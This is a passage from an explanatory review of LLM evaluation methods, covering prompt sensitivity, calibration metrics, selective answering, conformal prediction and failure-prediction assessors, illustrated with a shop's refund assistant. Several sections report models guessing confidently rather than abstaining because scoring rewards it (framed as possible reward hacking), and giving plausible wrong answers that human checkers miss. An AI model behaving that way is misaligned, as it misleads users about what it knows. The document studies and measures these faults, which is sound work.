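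A smaller effect seems to remain. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, corrected faulty templates, translated them into 14 more languages and tested newer open models. Scores on the new versions averaged 3.14 points lower than on the originals. The gap was 1.7 points in English, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 5.5 points in Russian.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase in newer models

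*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models and six open ones on a wider range of changes. Word-level changes included typos, extra spaces and deleted small words. Padding put characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The table shows how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

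| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The commercial models handled padding far better than the small open model did, but typos and similar damage still lowered their scores. These are the worst results in each group, so an ordinary typo would usually do less harm. On MMLU, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2%. Asking it to reason step by step made it more accurate but barely more robust, with the average drop shrinking from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

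Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the drops include some ordinary variation between runs. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and both companies have since released newer models. The question families in Humanity's First Exam suggest that even the latest models sometimes fail on a variation of an easy question, although the score for these families also counts inconsistency.

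Other results are more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what they would attend to first in various situations, such as when it starts to rain on a painting and a dog in a raincoat. It paraphrased 262 of the prompts and ran each paraphrase four times. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices.

The type of task may matter too. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that models applying explicit rules were robust to irrelevant stories. It contrasts this with other researchers' experiments, in which telling models about a text's source changed their open-ended evaluations of it. The shop could therefore put the 30-day rule in the assistant's instructions, instead of asking it to decide what seems fair.

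### Whether the fault is in the model or the scoring

If a model gives the right answer in an unexpected form, the software that scores it may mark it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies found.

They criticise two common methods. In rigid matching, software searches the reply for an expected phrase, so it can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. In log-likelihood scoring, software compares the model's probabilities for a few possible answers, such as the tokens A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without checking a written reply.

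Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, then rescored the replies using a second language model that was given the correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the original scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Rescoring reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark, where the older software could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

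This is strong evidence that bad scoring had inflated the spread in average scores, but weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. They present this as a high rate of agreement, but for the other 27%, the choice of template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. The models answered without random sampling, so the draws described earlier can't explain the differences. As with repeated runs, the average score can stay steady because gains and losses cancel.

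Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, raise another objection, which is that the judge may itself be sensitive to wording. They gave 25 judge models 880 items under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also repeated each instruction unchanged, so they could subtract the disagreement that comes from ordinary noise:

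effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical repeats

If a judge agrees with itself on 97% of repeats and 92% of reworded pairs, rewording lowers its agreement by 5 percentage points. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of judging task, and on two of them the drop met Bellibatlu and colleagues' threshold for practical importance. Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was the least stable task. Subtracting the two rates works badly for a very noisy judge, whose agreement is already too low to fall much further, so the researchers don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

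*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found larger effects, but it tested only 10 questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under two equivalent prompts on 8 of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7. But deciding which of two answers is better is harder than checking a reply against a known answer, as the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* did. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge with a different judge model, so these objections probably don't overturn their main result.

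A third explanation is that the prompts were unclear. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts with ones that stated the task and listed the allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across minimal prompts but only 2–3% across clear ones. But clear instructions sometimes made results worse on a news-sorting task. Adding two worked examples of each category was the most dependable remedy. The team tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters.

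All three explanations are probably partly right. Poor scoring and vague prompts account for many of the most dramatic numbers, such as Gemma-2's 25%. But neither seems likely to explain the drop reported in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), where typos cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even when the model reasoned step by step.

Rigid matching can also be the right test for a system in use. If the shop's payment software issues a refund only when it finds the word "APPROVE", a reply of "Of course, your money is on its way" leaves the customer without one. A tester who scored that reply as correct would miss the failure.

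### Reporting a range of scores

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 200 requests in all five versions. It gets 96% right in the original wording, 95% when paraphrased, 95.5% with reordered fields, 90% with the new date format and 92% with the irrelevant sentence. Reporting only the first figure would make the assistant look more reliable than it is. The mean is 93.7%, the worst score is 90% and the spread is 6 points. The tester should also report the share of requests it gets right in all five versions, which might be only 85%.

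Some spread appears by chance. If an assistant had a 95% chance of handling any request correctly, whatever the wording, the spread in its scores across five versions of a 200-request test would still average about 3.6 points, and across ten versions about 4.7. Spreads are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of versions and requests.

Romanou and colleagues use a measure that takes every version into account, not just the best and worst. They split the variance in a model's results into two parts:

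total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part of the variance comes from questions that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. Two assistants that are each right 80% of the time have the same total variance, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the first gets the same 80% of questions right in every wording, none of its variance comes from within questions. If the second gets every question right in exactly 8 of 10 wordings, all of its variance comes from within questions. In *Brittlebench*, the within-question share was more than a quarter for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits because each version was run only once, so ordinary randomness in the answers is counted as sensitivity to wording.

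*MEQA* (2025), a set of criteria for judging benchmarks, gives top marks for reporting the best score, the average and the full distribution, and for using at least 50 varied prompts per task. Few evaluators have the budget for that many prompts. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) used one prompt and three paraphrases to test whether small models could do routine jobs for agents. On some tasks, scores varied widely across the four wordings, and the paper advises anyone deploying a model on such tasks to check its reliability across several wordings.

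### What the choice of versions leaves out

A small spread shows only that the model is consistent across the versions tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* acknowledges that its result doesn't rule out effects from other rewordings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models kept producing new answers to the same question as the number of paraphrases rose to five, so a test with only one or two paraphrases would have missed some of the variation.

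Who writes the versions also matters. Many researchers ask a language model for paraphrases, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that these may be easier for models than the wording people use, because their language is more standard. The shop might learn little from tidy paraphrases about how the model handles a customer who types "ketle came 3rd march dont want it refnd??" on a phone.

That message also combines several changes, whereas most tests make one at a time. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, some pairs cut its accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did. The order of the two changes also affected the result.

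The shop also cannot assume that a format that suits one model will suit its replacement. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another.

Finally, a spread gives every version equal weight, but customers use some versions more often than others. How often they use each one can also change, just as day-30 returns become more common after Christmas. A weakness with American-style dates might matter little until the shop started selling in the United States.

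## Whether a model's stated confidence predicts its errors

Repeating and rewording requests can show how often an assistant fails, but not which individual decisions are wrong. If the assistant gave a confidence figure with each decision, and wrong decisions tended to get low figures, the shop could send those cases to a person and let the assistant handle the rest.

### Where a confidence figure can come from

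A language model already calculates a probability for each token in its answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so four tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.66. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. In this example, the fourth root is 0.9. Token probabilities also depend on wording. If a model could correctly answer either "Queens, New York" or "New York City", each phrase gets only part of the probability.

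Closed services often hide these probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how sure it is. Researchers call the reply, such as "90%", verbalized confidence. The model generates this reply as text, just as it generates an explanation of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it.

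A tester can also send the same question ten times at a temperature above zero and count matching answers. Eight approvals out of ten would give a confidence of 80%. This takes ten times as many queries, and the software has to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method also misses consistent mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer all 12 times to each of five contract questions, so those answers would have received a confidence of 100%.

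A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when its stated confidence isn't, or the reverse.

### Scoring ten decisions

Suppose the assistant decides ten refund requests and states its confidence in each decision. Staff then check the decisions and find three mistakes. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

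| Request | Confidence | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 80% | right | 0.04 |
| 6 | 80% | right | 0.04 |
| 7 | 80% | wrong | 0.64 |
| 8 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |

Calibration error measures how far confidence is from the actual success rate. The tester groups decisions with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The success rates here are 100%, 67% and 33%:

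calibration error = 0.4 × |0.90 − 1.00| + 0.3 × |0.80 − 0.67| + 0.3 × |0.60 − 0.33| = 0.16

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong decisions make 21 pairs. Requests 1 to 4 each have higher confidence than all three wrong decisions, so together they score 12. Requests 5 and 6 each have higher confidence than two wrong decisions and tie with the third, so they score 2.5 each. Request 8 scores 1. The total is 18 out of 21, or 0.86. A perfect score is 1, and chance gives 0.5. The ROC curve plots the share of right decisions with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong ones, for every possible threshold.

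The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.164. Lower is better.

Suppose another assistant makes the same ten decisions but always reports 70% confidence. It is right 70% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score is worse, at 0.21. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to explain why calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. Staff who rechecked only the original assistant's three decisions at 60% would find two of its three mistakes, but the second assistant's confidence scores wouldn't help them choose which decisions to recheck.

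The Brier score reflects both qualities, and a standard formula separates them:

Brier score = squared calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

0.164 = 0.031 − 0.077 + 0.210

Resolution measures how much the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, which is why the assistant that always reports 70% scores 0.21.

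### What tests of stated confidence have found

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. Researchers found that asking models with such training for their confidence could work better than reading token probabilities, but the stated figures were still too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

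More recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts their errors. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Some questions required careful calculation or mental simulation of moving objects. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 to about 0.12 when it used more reasoning.

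A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But Brier scores also improve with accuracy, and the volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stating those accuracy rates as the confidence for every answer would have given scores of 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer's confidence figures therefore added more information than Gemini's, though one person is a very small sample.

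A model's stated confidence also depends on how the tester asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a percentage, a label ranging from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. Correlations between the formats ranged from only −0.07 to 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so passing made sense only below 67% confidence. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90% confidence or more.

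They also compared the labels with agreement among ten answers and with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On 842 questions, about 28% of which the models got right, the results were:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal activity | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

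Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst resolution. After the researchers adjusted it, stated confidence never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. It stayed close to the average success rate, like the confidence of the assistant that always reports 70%.

Rescaling can bring a model's confidence down to a realistic level, but it doesn't make that confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 97% on 554 decisions, but only 53% of those decisions were right. Rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16 but left the AUROC, a measure of discrimination between right and wrong decisions, at about 0.63. Asking the model to state its confidence gave nearly the same results, with a calibration error of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65.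 Rabanser and colleagues report a related pattern in agents, whose calibration has improved more than their discrimination.

It is unclear whether stated confidence predicts errors better in more capable models. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano, but 0.64 for GPT-5 nano. Each model answered 108 questions, and GPT-5 got only about six wrong, so its score depends heavily on those six. GPT-5.5 did so well that the test could not measure how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. As models improve, testers will need harder questions to collect enough errors.

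### Asking about effort, or about the grade

Confidence may not be the best rating to ask a model for when predicting its errors. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, May 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics and languages. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with three feelings-related items such as pleasantness.

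Effort and ability ratings usually predicted errors better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, because the highest of seven noisy scores will usually beat one chosen in advance. But effort or ability was the best predictor for most models, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. The feelings-related ratings added little.

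A model's ratings of effort predicted its errors best on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while its ratings of ability and confidence were better predictors for factual recall. Recall errors were also easier to predict overall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim that a model observes its own effort, and it may only have learned which kinds of question are hard. But larger models gave lower effort ratings for the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend on the model as well as the question.

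In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge model would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". A phone running a small model could use such predictions to choose which questions to send to a larger one. Reasoning models often predicted their grades fairly well, but small models typically did no better than random guessing.

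The researchers then gave each model a report card listing its most common grade on each of five sets of questions. This made many of the small models' predictions far more accurate. Extra training on past grades raised accuracy by an average of 52 percentage points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 7 points for one with 8 billion, but slightly lowered it for the smallest model.

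A model can predict its own grades accurately without identifying any problem it can solve. If a weak model gets "bad" on 90% of competition mathematics problems, it can be right 90% of the time by always predicting "bad". Ashley and colleagues note that trained predictions were much better for small models, whose grades were more concentrated. A report card can therefore help decide which kinds of question to pass on, as could a separate predictor trained on past results, but it may not help much with individual questions. The models were also predicting the judge's opinion, which may be wrong.

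### Answering only above a threshold

In selective answering, software acts on decisions whose confidence reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a person. For the ten refund decisions, the choices are:

| Threshold | Share answered automatically | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 80% | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 60% | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a curve that rises from 0% at the left to 30% at the right. The assistant that always reports 70% confidence has no such curve, because it either answers everything, with 30% errors, or answers nothing. Testers should report both the error rate and the share answered, since a system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) likewise considers the error rate when judging whether answering less is a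 failure.

The shop could set the threshold from its costs. If a wrong decision costs $40 and a staff check costs $4, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the assistant should act alone only at 90% confidence or more. This calculation needs calibrated confidence. The shop can also choose a threshold by looking at error rates in past decisions, which works even if decisions made at "90%" confidence are right only 75% of the time. This method can't compensate for poor discrimination, and it needs far more than ten decisions, because a run of four without an error is consistent with a failure rate above 50%.

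Letting the model decide whether to answer is less dependable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard questions, sometimes after rating their effort, ability and confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 32.2% without the ratings and 41.5% with them. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed, going from 52.4% to 53.2%, even though its ratings helped to predict its errors. The shop should probably use ordinary software to compare the figure with the threshold.

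### Conformal prediction

A confidence threshold that worked on past decisions is not guaranteed to work on future ones. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, provides a limited guarantee, but sometimes only by listing several possible answers instead of one.

Suppose the assistant gives a probability to each of three decisions: approve, refuse or ask for more information. The shop wants a list that includes the right decision at least 80% of the time.

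1. Staff determine the right decision for nine past requests, which are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, the software subtracts the probability that the assistant gave to the right decision from 1. A high score means the assistant gave that decision little chance.
3. The software sorts the scores. Suppose they are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.
4. It multiplies the number of cases plus one by the target, rounding up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60.
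5. For a new request, it lists every decision that scores 0.60 or less, meaning every decision with a probability of at least 0.40.

If the assistant gives "approve" a probability of 0.93, the list contains only that decision, and the software can act on it. If it gives "approve" 0.50 and "refuse" 0.42, the list contains both, so a person decides.

The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. More precisely, if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the list includes the right answer with a probability of at least 80%, however bad the model is. A model with uninformative probabilities produces long lists.

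The 80% is an average over both new requests and possible sets of calibration cases. With only nine cases, about one set in five would produce a cut-off whose lists include the right decision less than 70% of the time. Using more cases reduces this risk.

The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each kind of request. The lists could leave out the right decision for every day-30 return and still meet the target overall. It doesn't hold separately for single-decision lists either, and those are the ones the shop would act on automatically. Suppose 60 of 100 requests produce a single decision, 40 produce two, and 20 of the lists leave out the right decision. If all 20 are single-decision lists, a third of the automatic decisions are wrong.

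Like the rule of three, the guarantee no longer holds if new requests stop resembling the earlier ones or the model changes. The shop would then have to repeat the procedure with new calibration cases. Free-text answers are even harder to handle, because the software first needs a list of candidate answers to choose from.

### Whether scoring rewards guessing

Even if models can produce useful confidence figures, they often give a confident wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that training creates these errors, often called hallucinations, and that the way models are scored then preserves them.

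In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but there is no pattern to birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid:

error rate when generating ≥ about 2 × error rate when judging validity

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong, even if the training data contains no mistakes. Facts that appear once matter because their share is a good estimate of how many facts the data missed completely.

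Later training could teach the model to abstain, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. On such a benchmark, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that guessing always raises the expected score on multiple-choice questions, but on open questions it does so only if the model has some relevant information.

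They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table compares ordinary accuracy with a score that subtracts a point for each error, a penalty the model is told about.

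| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with check | Penalty score, normal | Penalty score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for every model and looked like an improvement under the stated penalty, but a developer who judged it only by accuracy would have rejected it each time.

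This shows that scoring can discourage a useful safeguard, but not that it caused the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them in an experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows roughly equally little about both, but the honest response differs.

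Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation and propose an external system that checks claims against a structured source of facts and blocks unsupported ones. They argue that a language model must always continue the text and has no internal state that represents knowing or not knowing, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. But "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, and they accept that models can learn to produce it. Their claim that models have no usable signal also conflicts with evidence from models' internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy there, although it was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated.

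Changing the rewards seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers may still have commercial reasons to avoid such rewards, because users might leave a chatbot that often declines to answer. The AI researcher Wei Xing told *Science* that "fixing hallucinations would kill the product," as quoted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

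The shop could act without waiting for developers by writing the cost of a wrong refund into the assistant's instructions. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach, putting the payoffs in the prompt and leaving the model unchanged. This might not be enough. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 or 9 points but didn't use the consistency check, all four models still answered so often that their scores fell below zero, lower than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question.

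## Predicting success from the task

A model usually states its confidence after it has done the work, but someone else can predict whether it will succeed before it runs, by looking at the task. If the shop could tell from a customer's message that its assistant would probably answer it wrongly, a member of staff could help that customer from the start.

### How well people predict a model's mistakes

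People predict whether a chatbot will succeed at a task whenever they decide what to give it. With other people, they can usually assume that someone who can solve a hard problem can also solve easy ones of the same kind.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested whether models follow that rule. On tasks such as addition and anagrams, models did better on the questions that people found easier. But even the largest versions, with the most training in following instructions, failed some of the easy ones, so users couldn't safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. Earlier models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently missed.

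Also in 2024, Keyon Vafa and two colleagues studied how people generalise from what they have seen a model do. They collected about 19,000 examples of people revising their expectations after seeing an answer. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

For example, suppose customers trust a weak model with only 20 easy requests, and it gets 19 right. They overestimate how much more a stronger model can do, so they trust it with 80 requests, and it gets 68 right. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $10, the weak model gains $9 and the stronger one loses $52.

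In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues review a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. They also describe work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people could not reliably judge from a model's explanation whether a statement was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident whether or not the statement was true.

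All these experiments used models that are now at least two years old, and people have since had time to learn. But the leading models still failed some of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, which suggests that the problem remains.

### Training a program to predict

An assessor is a separate program that estimates whether a given model will succeed on a given instance. The shop could build one in four steps:

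1. Staff mark several thousand of the assistant's past decisions as right or wrong.
2. Software describes each request with a set of numbers, such as its length, the days since delivery and how many items it mentions.
3. A learning program looks for patterns that link those numbers to the marks.
4. For a new request, the assessor gives a probability of success, such as 0.83.

The shop would test the assessor on requests it had kept out of the training data. It would measure calibration error and AUROC, which are also used to evaluate a model's own confidence.

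*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that an assessor can make its prediction before the model runs. The shop could therefore avoid paying to run the model on requests it is likely to get wrong.

In research that Zhou and colleagues review, a small language model used as an assessor learned to predict a larger model's failures and rejected nearly half of them. In another project, assessors covering more than 100 tasks predicted success better than the models' own confidence did.

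The main weakness of assessors is that they often do badly on new kinds of task. Suppose most of the day-30 returns in the shop's records were kettles. An assessor that reads the text might learn to associate kettles with errors, then miss the same error in a request about a toaster. To avoid this, it needs a description of what makes a request hard, whatever the product.

### Eighteen scales for any question

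Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to give such a description in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*. They released the paper as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published it on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

The method rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven measure how much the question requires abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five measure the knowledge it requires, from everyday facts to natural science. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to complete it, since both can make a question harder without demanding more ability. A separate score from 0 to 100 measures how hard the answer is to guess. For example, a multiple-choice question with four options scores 75.

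Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5 or more". Level 2 means that a group of about 100 people from the general population would very probably include someone who could answer the question, and level 4 means the same for a group of about 10,000. For example, one question asks how long a 4 cm by 6 cm picture will be when enlarged to a width of 10 cm. The human raters and GPT-4o both put its demand for mathematical knowledge at level 2.

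GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead made little difference to the final predictions.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. They defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 fails about half of the level 4 questions.

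Unlike an accuracy score, an ability shouldn't depend on how many hard questions a benchmark includes. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural-science questions right, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but the curve and the ability would stay the same.

Larger models mostly scored higher on the knowledge scales. Training models to reason step by step raised their abilities in logic, mathematics and understanding other people's minds, although few questions tested this last ability.

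Abilities also help explain why a model can do well on one test and badly on another. On a benchmark of olympiad-style mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 61.8% of the "easy" questions right but 13.3% of the "hard" ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the hard set has more questions at level 4 for reasoning, which is close to the model's ability. The curve is steepest there, so a small increase in demand causes a large drop in accuracy.

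### Working out one prediction

The preprint illustrates the idea with four unnamed abilities instead of 18. A model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model exceeds the demand on three abilities but falls two levels short on the second, so the prediction is failure.

The supplement gives a formula that turns such a comparison into a number. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability and converts the difference *x* into a probability:

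chance on one scale = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

We can then combine the four chances, for example by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Without the formula's extra term for lucky guesses, this gives 0.52. Simplifying the question so that it demands only 1 on scale B would raise the result to 0.82.

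A result of 0.52 does not clearly predict failure. Using only the weakest ability, on the assumption that a model needs every ability at once, would give 0.12. An ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, would give 0.67. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of averaging, and the one that best separated successes from failures penalized weak abilities slightly less than the geometric mean does. Its AUROC was 0.757, but its calibration error was about 0.11, so it is better for ranking questions by risk than for estimating the chance of success on any one of them.

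For their main results, they instead trained an assessor for each model. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, and its only inputs were the 18 demand levels and the figure for guessing. The formula is still useful for explaining a low score, since it shows which shortfall is responsible.

### How well the scales predict

The preprint compares this assessor with two others. One uses numbers that represent the words in the question, and the other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table shows their AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

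| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Numbers for the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Llama trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

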